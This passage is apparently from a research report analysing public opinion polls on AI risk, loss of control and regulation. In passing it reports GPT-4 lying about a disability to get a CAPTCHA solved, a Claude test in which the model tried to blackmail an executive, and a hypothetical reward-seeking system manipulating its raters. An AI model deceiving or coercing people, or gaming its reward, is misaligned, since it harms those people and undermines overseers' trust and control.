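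How each pollster recruited respondents may explain some of this. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the older people it reaches are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. Monmouth's 2015 results suggest that such people worry less. YouGov's younger respondents were also more concerned than its older ones about asteroids and alien invasions, by about the same margin as for AI. Their answers about AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to worry about the end of the world.

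In the same 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. MarketingProfs reports that at the low point of the series, in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were still concerned. But in summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users.

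These results are compatible if heavy users think AI is powerful, which would make both its benefits and a catastrophe more believable to them. The frequent users of April 2023 were also early adopters, who may have followed warnings about AI more closely than later users did. Using AI probably doesn't make people fear extinction, because use spread quickly in 2023 and 2024 while concern fell.

Concern about AI has come to differ more by party. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included robots or AI, a difference small enough to be noise. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly the more worried party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.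 President Trump had been dismissing fears about AI, and some people in both parties may have answered partly out of support for him or opposition to him.

Many voters in both parties share this fear. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

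## Which AI dangers worry people most?

A danger can worry most people and still rank low among their worries. Suppose a pollster shows 100 people a list of ten AI dangers, and 70 of them call loss of control worrying. If everyone then picks their three biggest worries, only 10 people might choose loss of control, because most of the 70 worry more about jobs, scams and fake videos. The other nine dangers would share the remaining 290 picks, an average of about 32 each. A danger that worries only 35 people would rank above loss of control if all 35 put it in their top three.

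In April 2023, nearly half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses "salience" to mean an issue's ranking among the problems the public considers important, and connects it to the issue's weight in policymaking. But rankings depend heavily on the list of dangers a survey offers. If everyone picks three dangers from a list of ten, an average of 30% of people pick each one. With a list of twenty, the average falls to 15%, even if people are just as worried.

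### Eight stories about AI

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how people in the UK responded to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. A market research company surveyed 1,078 people for the BBC. Those who had heard of AI, 85% of the total, read each story as a single sentence, with no label saying whether it was good or bad. They rated how it made them feel from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned. The results for the four fearful stories were:

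| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: people rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Uprising ranked third by the share of people concerned, but by average score it tied with obsolescence as the most worrying story. Only about a fifth of people expected uprising to affect them in their lifetime, compared with more than a third for obsolescence.

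The wording makes the ranking hard to interpret. The uprising sentence didn't mention computers disobeying or hurting anyone. The obsolescence sentence combined over-reliance on machines with the loss of jobs, relationships and socialising, and Cave and colleagues admitted that it unintentionally overlapped with alienation. The obsolescence result therefore doesn't measure fear about jobs alone, and some of the people worried by that sentence may have been thinking of machines that nobody dares to switch off.

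Some of the hopeful stories worried people too. Twice as many were concerned as excited about AI providing smarter weapons for "our military".

### Thirteen problems and fifteen global risks

In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe also asked what governments and technology companies should pay attention to. Each respondent considered five of 13 AI problems, chosen at random. They estimated how likely each problem was to affect many people within ten years and rated how important it was to manage, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). Data privacy had the highest average importance, at 2.62. Respondents thought surveillance and fake or harmful online content were most likely to affect Americans, at 69% each. The full results are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

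Two of the 13 problems resemble loss of control. "Value alignment" described AI systems that unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. It ranked sixth in importance, with a score of 2.55. "Critical AI systems failure" described an accident with military or infrastructure systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It ranked last, with 2.47.

Oddly, respondents rated critical failures as less important than value alignment, though critical failures would kill far more people. Zhang and Dafoe suggested this was because critical failures seemed less likely. That is only partly convincing, because respondents gave critical failures a 55% chance of affecting many Americans, against 60% for value alignment, and the difference in deaths is far larger. They also gave autonomous weapons a 55% chance but rated them third for importance. Perhaps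 a disaster as large as a critical failure sounded too much like fiction to take seriously.

Only 0.15 points on a scale of three separate the first-ranked problem from the last, so respondents thought a catastrophic failure almost as important to manage as data privacy. Ratings varied more by age than by problem. About 85% of people older than 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

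Respondents to the same survey rated 15 risks to the world, each of which would seriously affect at least a tenth of its population. "Harmful consequences of AI" tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, at 45%, and had the second-lowest impact rating, just above failure to address climate change. The question covered only the next ten years, so people who feared AI in the long run may still have given it a low rating. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which aren't believable as forecasts because together they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade.

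### Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans

The largest ranking since ChatGPT's release comes from Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude. For this ranking, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried.

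Job loss worried the most people, at 64%, and ranked first in every state. "Cognitive dependency", meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves, worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. No other harm worried a majority. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that rogue AI came last in Anthropic's chart, at 27%.

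The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the order of the top three. But Anthropic wrote the list and has an interest in the results. It sells AI, and it published the results alongside its own policy proposals, which include independent safety tests and government powers to block dangerous systems. The low ranking for rogue AI is a little more credible because it doesn't obviously help the case for those powers. The ranking could still suit Anthropic, though, because a public that worries mainly about misuse may blame criminals and governments more than the companies that build AI.

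The 27% also looks low compared with the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov asked directly about that one danger, while Anthropic's respondents first had to mark, from a list of 20, the dangers that concerned them personally. Someone who thinks rogue AI is a problem for humanity in general may not have marked it. Others may have skipped it because "going rogue" is a phrase from films.

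Cognitive dependency is not quite the over-dependence that makes an off switch useless. Anthropic came closer to measuring that when it asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Together, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of Americans would feel significant disruption, and that more than half of that group don't worry about dependency.

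Fear of job loss followed a similar pattern, affecting 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Familiarity may reassure people, or those who expect AI to help them may be quicker to start using it.

### Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns

A much smaller study in October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, produced a different order. As Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?*, the website recruited 403 Americans online, explained 16 concerns to them one at a time in random order, and asked how concerned they were about each, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

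Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. In all three, people use AI against other people. Job loss ranked fourth. Giving more and more control to AI systems ranked seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, ranked 13th. Possible suffering by AI systems ranked last by a wide margin.

The order in the middle of this ranking is unreliable. The top three concerns scored clearly higher than nearly everything else, but the next 12 were close together, and many of their confidence intervals overlapped. Another sample of 403 people could easily put superintelligence ninth or job loss eighth. Every concern except AI suffering averaged more than 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so even 13th place reflects a fair amount of worry.

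The descriptions also combined different dangers. The one for superintelligence warned that nobody might be able to control it, but also that one person might use it to control the world, which would be misuse. The one for giving up control mentioned YouTube and TikTok choosing what people watch. Many people already find this annoying, which may have helped this gradual loss of control score higher than the sudden kind.

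The study may also help explain why job loss was more prominent in Anthropic's survey. Before seeing the list, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Anthropic asked about personal concern, which should favour dangers like job loss over dangers like authoritarian rule.

### What might cause human extinction?

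The best comparison of views before and after ChatGPT's release comes from Britain, where YouGov has repeatedly asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The figures come from *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (YouGov, 2016), the January tables of YouGov (2022), and *There has been a 10pt increase* (YouGov, 2023).

| Likely cause | 2016 | January 2022 | Mid-2023 |
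|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% |

The two-point rise for AI between 2016 and 2022 may be due only to a change in the list of options. The 2016 list included a zombie outbreak, which 2% chose, and the 2022 list did not. If those people had chosen AI instead, that would account for the increase.

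The ten-point rise by 2023 is much harder to attribute to chance or to a change in the list of answers. With samples of about 1,750, the size of the January 2022 survey, chance would rarely move the figure by more than two points. The rise doesn't look like the result of a shorter list either. If YouGov had dropped a popular answer, the people who had chosen it would probably have spread across several other causes, but AI was the only cause to gain between February 2022 and mid-2023. The 2023 survey came around the time that leading AI researchers signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so such warnings may have contributed as much to the rise as chatbots did.

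But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. They seem to have changed their minds more about what might end humanity than about whether anything soon would. In another question, only 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society.

Events unrelated to AI can also change a ranking. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov found that the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so some could add nuclear war without dropping another.

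In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, compared with 8% for a pandemic and 42% for nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov let Americans choose up to three causes, and AI came fifth with 16%. The extra choices could account for most of the difference, because the share choosing a pandemic was also about three times as high in the YouGov poll, at 26%.

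The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more public discussion of such risks, asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list. Among its American respondents, 24% mentioned AI, robots or computers. That is higher than YouGov's 16%, although people usually mention fewer dangers when they aren't prompted. One reason may be that they weren't prompted with other dangers either, such as volcanoes or dying bees. The sample was also only about 300 people from a website for paid online studies, who may well think about computers more than most.

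### People using AI or AI acting alone

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which concerned them more, misuse of AI or something close to loss of control. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. More people chose misuse, but the result doesn't show how strongly they lean that way. Someone who fears misuse slightly more than runaway agents counts the same as someone who finds the idea of runaway agents ridiculous. In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, so at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents. Many of them probably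 fear both misuse and autonomous agents.

The choice also leaves out harms that nobody intends and no agent causes by itself, such as job loss, dependence, and companies releasing faulty products. It doesn't clearly cover a person who deliberately releases an agent that nobody can then stop. And an autonomous agent might do harm but still obey an order to shut down, so even the 33% is an imprecise measure of fear about losing control.

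Misuse may have had an advantage because it is the broader option, covering criminals, terrorists, dictators and armies. YouGov's January 2022 survey shows how much such grouping can matter. When asked whether extinction was more likely to come from an environmental cause or from technology, such as nuclear weapons, 51% of Britons chose the environment and 27% chose technology. But when the same people picked from the full list, nuclear war came first, because the list split environmental dangers into climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and several others.

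### Comparing the two periods

Among Americans, job loss ranked 12th in importance of Zhang and Dafoe's 13 problems in 2018 and first of Anthropic's 20 harms in 2025. The questions differ too much to show a real change, because someone can fear for their job without thinking that governments or technology companies should do anything about it. Concern about jobs was also common in Britain well before ChatGPT. In the 2016 British Science Association survey reported by Robohub, 60% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, while 36% thought it threatened humanity's survival.

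Cognitive dependency went from unranked to second place, possibly only because the list of answers changed. None of the 13 problems listed in 2018 resembled it, so nobody could choose it. Adding a popular new answer also moves every danger below it down a place. People had this fear before it was added to the list. Slashdot users argued about dependence on machines in 2000, and over-reliance was part of the story that worried Britons most in 2019.

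Loss of control stayed near the bottom of the American lists. A critical systems failure ranked last of 13 in 2018, and rogue AI ranked last of 20 in Anthropic's 2025 chart. The lower rank does not necessarily mean that people became less worried, because the 2025 list was longer and its item described an AI acting on its own, whereas the 2018 item described an accident.

The most stable pattern is that Americans ranked misuse above AI acting on its own. In 2018 they thought surveillance, cyberattacks and fake content were more likely to affect them than value alignment or critical failures. In 2025 they worried more about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about rogue AI, and Clearer Thinking's participants put scams and authoritarian control well above superintelligence. The lists and questions differed so much that the wording of any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern.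 The British stories from 2019 are a partial exception, because 45% of people were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people and only 34% about smarter weapons. But the sentence about weapons presented them as a way to strengthen the country's own military, which isn't what most people think of as misuse.

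## How do people explain why an AI might escape control?

Suppose an AI agent that runs a power grid cuts off a town, and days later nobody has stopped it. People could explain this in at least four ways. The agent might have developed a will of its own and started resisting its operators. Its programmers might have told it to keep costs down, without foreseeing that it would cut off a town that was too expensive to supply. The company might have left out a manual override to save money. Or the engineers might have an override but not dare to use it, because the last people who could run the grid by hand have retired.

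Someone who holds any of these views can tell a pollster that they fear AI acting on its own, but the views point to different causes and remedies.

### Four explanations and their remedies

The most familiar explanation is that the machine develops a will of its own and rebels. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), an online survey of Americans, one respondent believed that AI was already trying to remove the limits people put on it, and added, "Terminator did not end well for the humans." If the danger comes from machines with wishes of their own, the obvious remedy is to avoid building machines that could have them. A Slashdot commenter in 2004 instead suggested treating intelligent machines so well that they have no reason to revolt.

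A machine could also cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal, even if it had no feelings about anybody. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, a study of two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) summarise a post about an advanced system whose reward depends on feedback from people. Its makers would want it to earn good feedback by being useful, but the poster feared that it would "modify humans directly", changing the people who give the feedback to earn the same reward. To prevent this, engineers would have to define the reward more carefully and test how the system earns it before giving the system any power.

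Other people blame the companies that own the AI. A Civiqs respondent wrote that companies were neglecting safety features and "moving too fast to chase profit with AI." On this view, a safe design may well exist, but the company won't pay for it or wait for it. Better engineering alone would achieve little, and the remedy would be an outside body that can inspect AI companies and penalise them.

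The last explanation is that people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, as Kaczynski predicted in the passage that Joy quoted. One Reddit user in Zhu and colleagues' study had repeatedly failed to "reach a human" at an organisation that used AI to deal with the public, and worried about a future at the "mercy of apathetic AI agents". The organisation could presumably still hire people to answer the phone, so this is at most an early stage of the process. The remedy is to keep people who are able and allowed to take over. In Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life*, a survey of 4,135 American adults from May 2017, 87% favoured requiring every driverless vehicle to carry someone who could take control in an emergency.

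These explanations can be combined, since a company in a hurry is more likely to give its system a bad goal. But what would reassure people depends on which explanation they believe. Proof that machines have no feelings might calm someone who fears a rebellion, but it would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the machines' owners.

### Reasons in people's own words

In a Civiqs survey in the summer of 2025, about two-thirds of Americans said they did not trust AI to be safe. Civiqs also asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It used AI to help sort 4,565 typed answers into 11 categories, and counted each answer only under its strongest concern. The question assumes that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out the few people who disagreed or weren't sure.

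| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and false information | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job losses and economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, as in *Terminator* | 8% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental damage, or cheating in education | 3% |

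Most of the answers that Civiqs quotes under "lack of control" are about companies and regulators, so the 12% mainly measures distrust of the people in charge of AI. That figure probably understates how many people blame AI's owners, because Civiqs counted some of them in other categories. One person whose answer it counted under jobs wrote, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me."

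The 11% figure for dependence overstates how many people fear permanently handing decisions over to AI. Civiqs describes people who worried that AI makes users lazy, weakens their creativity or replaces their friends. These are mostly harms to individuals, like the cognitive dependency in Anthropic's survey.

Only 8% mainly feared autonomous AI, far below the 27% who marked rogue AI as a worry in Anthropic's survey, but Anthropic's respondents could mark as many worries as they liked. Some of the 8% weren't describing a rebellion. One expected that within 10 to 15 years AI might "become autonomous and work outside the parameters of its makers". A badly specified goal could cause that without the AI becoming conscious.

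Civiqs has no category for bad goals. The closest is its largest category, mistakes and false information, where most respondents complained about chatbots that get facts wrong. But one respondent called AI a machine "designed to give answers that look right, not answers that are accurate", which describes a badly specified goal in everyday language. The respondent understood that a system can do exactly what its makers rewarded and still not do what its users need, but did not suggest that such a system might escape control.

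Pew Research Center's survey gives some idea of what people said before ChatGPT. Nearly six in ten adults would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. When Pew asked them why, roughly seven in ten, or about 40% of all adults, mentioned a lack of trust, a fear of losing control or general worries about safety. The figure combines three reasons, so the share who feared losing control could be much smaller. Those who did were thinking of their own loss of control as passengers without a steering wheel, and the company that ran the car might still be able to stop it.

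The Pew and Civiqs questions differ too much to show a trend, but some people answering Pew in 2017 raised the subject of control unprompted when they could imagine being inside the machine. Respondents were less sure that human supervision would solve the problem in other settings. Only 48% said they would feel better about a robot carer for older people if a human operator could always monitor it remotely.

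### Independence or feelings?

In stories about rebellious machines, the machine usually both acts independently and has feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested which of these traits makes AI seem threatening. In four experiments, American adults recruited online read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

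Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, meaning it could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. In one example, a breeze cools the room, and Corion turns itself on and reads about wind and heat instead of calculating. Others read that Corion was sentient, with senses, moods and emotions, and that it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Comparison groups read that it lacked these abilities. Everyone then read a story in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

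Finally, participants rated statements about AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements measured how harmful they thought AI might be, for example to future generations. Three more measured their support for banning certain kinds of advanced AI. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some participants read about a Corion that acted independently but felt nothing, and others read about one that had feelings but could not act by itself.

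| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | About 0.24 | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | About 0.11 | None detected |

The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For the last two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues instead reported partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the description accounts for. It was .01 in the third experiment and .003 in the fourth. For these two, the table uses the approximation d ≈ 2√(F/N), where F is the test statistic (10.44 and 4.10, respectively) and N is the number of participants.

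All of these effects are small. With a d of 0.28, a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would rate AI as more harmful than a random person from the comparison group would about 58% of the time. With a d of 0.11, this falls to 53%, compared with 50% by chance. The largest experiment, which should be the most reliable, found the smallest effect. Readers did notice the difference between the descriptions. In the first experiment, ratings of Corion's autonomy rose from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale.

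Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where participants weren't told how autonomous Corion was. Those who read that Corion had feelings rated it about 37 points more autonomous than the comparison group did. In the later experiments, participants were told about its autonomy separately, and feelings no longer made a detectable difference to perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience had seemed threatening because people assumed that a machine with feelings would also act for itself. Another explanation they offer is that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when people were reading different news about AI.

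If the first explanation is right, people who fear a machine becoming conscious mostly fear that it will act on its own. Hearing that AI has no feelings would then do little to reassure them, unless they also heard that somebody could stop it.

Autonomy never increased support for bans. Sentience increased it in the second experiment, slightly reduced it in the third and had no detectable effect in the fourth. But the proposed bans covered things like AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. A rule requiring a working off switch would have better addressed the danger of an assistant that turns itself on. Corion also never disobeyed an order or hurt anyone, so the experiments measured reactions to an independent machine rather than one that had escaped control.

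### Does human-like language make AI seem harder to control?

Journalists and companies often write that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics say this gives people mistaken ideas about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science or AI, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

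Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each set, one describing the systems in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Both versions of the language model articles state that nobody fully understands these models, but the human-like version refers to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain version to "the mechanisms behind them".

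Participants rated three statements about losing control of AI before reading and three different ones afterwards. One earlier statement was that advanced AI may become harder to override, and one later statement was that people may no longer be able to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were generally more extreme. The falls therefore don't show that reading reassured anyone, and only the differences between groups are informative.

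| Reading material | Change in agreement on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 |

Averaged over the two technologies, human-like wording made a difference of only about 0.03 points. Hou and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results, and found the results about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. They count any factor above three as moderate evidence, so this is reasonable support for the wording having no effect.

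However, the support comes mainly from recommendation systems, which few people have in mind when they fear losing control of AI. For language models alone the factor was 1.94, which is inconclusive. A larger experiment would be needed to find out whether human-like wording makes language models seem slightly harder to control. The participants also read for less than an hour, whereas people who follow the news encounter such language for years.

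The topic of the articles seems to have mattered more than the wording. Agreement fell less among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems. The difference was about 0.37 points, three times the largest gap between two wordings. The comparison is fair because Hou and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, though they didn't set out to compare topics. Someone who has just read about film suggestions may picture a streaming service when asked whether people could turn AI off.

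The remaining 97 participants read warnings, including one from Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's account of a test in which its Claude model tried to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their agreement with the statements about losing control fell less than any other group's, which suggests the warnings had some influence. The researchers' own test of this change was inconclusive, but it compared the group's answers before and after reading, so the switch to more extreme statements distorted the result.

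### Online discussion since 2022

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. A program found recurring topics, and a language model labelled each post. Predictions about the future of AI became much less common as users got used to the product. Posts about emotional support and attachment to ChatGPT became more common from May 2024, after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model.

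Only one of the 86 topics that Dai and colleagues tracked covered social collapse and threats to humanity's existence, and neither of their main findings, on everyday use and emotional attachment, involves it. But discussion of this topic may not have declined as other speculation did, because its frequency changed over time much like that of the emotional topics.

About 2,500 posts, or 1.8% of the total, discussed whether AI is conscious or sentient. Many of the people who discussed the idea seem to have found it appealing. Posts about companionship with ChatGPT were 3.5 times as likely as the average post to mention sentience. In a typical example, a user reports that the chatbot has admitted to having emotions and says it cares. These users see a sentient chatbot as a friend. Likewise, in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, describing Corion as sentient generally made people more willing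 to say that AI deserves fair or respectful treatment.

The forums that Zhu and colleagues studied look very different. A language model assigned each post one main theme, and 146 posts were mainly about alignment, threats to humanity's existence and AI acting on its own. That is 12.3% of the 1,185 posts in the published counts, although the researchers collected 2,428.

The figure also depends on pooling r/AIDangers with r/ChatbotAddiction. Posts about addiction, relapse, coping and mental health made up 38.6% of those counted, and most of them probably came from r/ChatbotAddiction. If all of them did, the 146 posts would be at least a fifth of the counted posts from r/AIDangers. People join r/ChatGPT because they use the product and r/AIDangers because they are already worried, so how common fear of runaway AI appears depends on which forum a researcher studies.

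The word "control" means different things in different forums. People who write about chatbot addiction have usually lost control of their own habits, like the user who had exchanged "almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot". This resembles gradually handing decisions over to AI, but it involves only one person, who can still delete the app.

Many of the arguments in these posts resemble ones made on Slashdot in 2000. One poster thought, as Ben had, that nearly every job except manual labour was in danger. Another insisted that "we ain't building intelligence here", which is close to ucblockhead's view that it would take centuries to make computers think. xant had compared machines and people to orange trees and polar bears, and a Reddit user now compared people to livestock, whose owners are far more intelligent than the animals.

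The evidence people offer has changed more. Slashdot readers reasoned from Moore's law, short stories and the bugs in their own computers. A Reddit user could point to the language model GPT-4, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites, by falsely claiming to have a disability. Reddit users had also heard far more from experts, so their fears partly repeat the experts' own. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of the risks.

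None of the 14 themes that Zhu and colleagues found on the forum r/AIDangers covers gilroy's hope that intelligent machines would be worthy heirs to humanity. People may still hold that hope, since those who do have little reason to post on a forum about the dangers of AI.

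## What do people want done to keep AI under control?

In March 2012, interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people in 27 countries whether they agreed that robots require careful management, and 91% did. The figure was 89% at the end of 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). In 2017 the pollsters added AI to the statement, and 88% agreed.

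People can agree that robots need careful management without knowing who should manage them, how, or what it would cost. They can also like robots. In 2012, 70% of Europeans viewed robots positively, so at least 61% must have both liked robots and wanted them managed carefully.

In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed 80,396 interviews from the three surveys. Between 2012 and 2017, general approval of robots fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and people's comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell by three-tenths. Yet the share of Europeans who said robots need careful management hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly, so agreement with the statement is a poor measure of wariness.

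Many of them probably weren't thinking about loss of control either. The interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps people "without constant guidance or instruction", such as a co-worker on a factory floor or a robot cleaner. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that 87% had never used a robot. Someone picturing a factory robot might take careful management to mean a fence and an emergency stop button.

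Zhang and Dafoe put the same idea to Americans in their 2018 survey. They randomly gave each person a statement about AI, robots or both, and the choice made no detectable difference, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. This suggests that adding AI to the European statement in 2017 had little effect on the result, though Americans' answers are only indirect evidence about Europeans. Agreement with the statement is a poor measure of worry, because the same Americans rated AI among the least likely and least harmful of 15 global risks, and only 22% opposed developing it.

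In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" is as vague as "careful management" and as hard to oppose, but 74% chose "very important" rather than "somewhat important", so few agreed half-heartedly.

### A person who can take over

In Pew's 2017 survey, 87% of Americans favoured a more definite rule, which would require every driverless vehicle to have a person in it who could take over. That rule would also be costly, because companies would still have to pay someone to ride in each driverless truck.

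People also want humans to keep control of decisions about other people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults online in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all. About a third would let it assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this reluctance, since 72% of the sample had used a major AI tool.

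Many people want a human involved even when the machine is better at the job. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% wanted an AI and a human to read their scans together, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. Adding a doctor could make the results more accurate if the doctor catches the AI's rare mistakes, or less accurate if the doctor overrules it when it is right.

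The broadest version of this demand comes from a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The question is closer to the subject than nearly any other about remedies, but respondents could have been thinking of very different situations. A parole board that checks an AI's advice needs only a human supervisor. If engineers have to shut down a system that resists them, the supervisor must also notice the problem in time and have a switch that works.

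### Who should set the rules?

In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55% of Americans favoured and 41% opposed a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of medicines and medical devices. The poll's margin of error was 5.7 points, so supporters may not have been a majority. Seventy percent of Democrats supported the agency, compared with 36% of Republicans.

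The differences by age are more surprising, because adults under 35 were the least worried that AI could threaten the human race, yet 76% of them wanted the agency, compared with just under half of everyone older. People's views of regulation must therefore depend on much besides their fear of AI, probably including what they think of federal agencies in general.

Support was much higher in September 2026, when Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Eighty-six percent were in favour and 9% against. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but the questions also differ. Someone who dislikes the federal government can oppose a new federal agency and still welcome "independent" standards, which might come from scientists or engineers. Another 2023 poll, summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling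 Memo* (2026), found 56% support for a federal agency, almost the same as Monmouth's result.

Distrust of AI companies is one obvious reason to want rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

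But people have little confidence in the government either. In early 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in its ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Two-thirds of people in the CBS News survey doubted that the government would act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither party.

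Despite this, most Americans want the government to do more. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought it had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which used the same question wording both times, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. That five-point rise is about the smallest change that polls of this kind can distinguish from chance.

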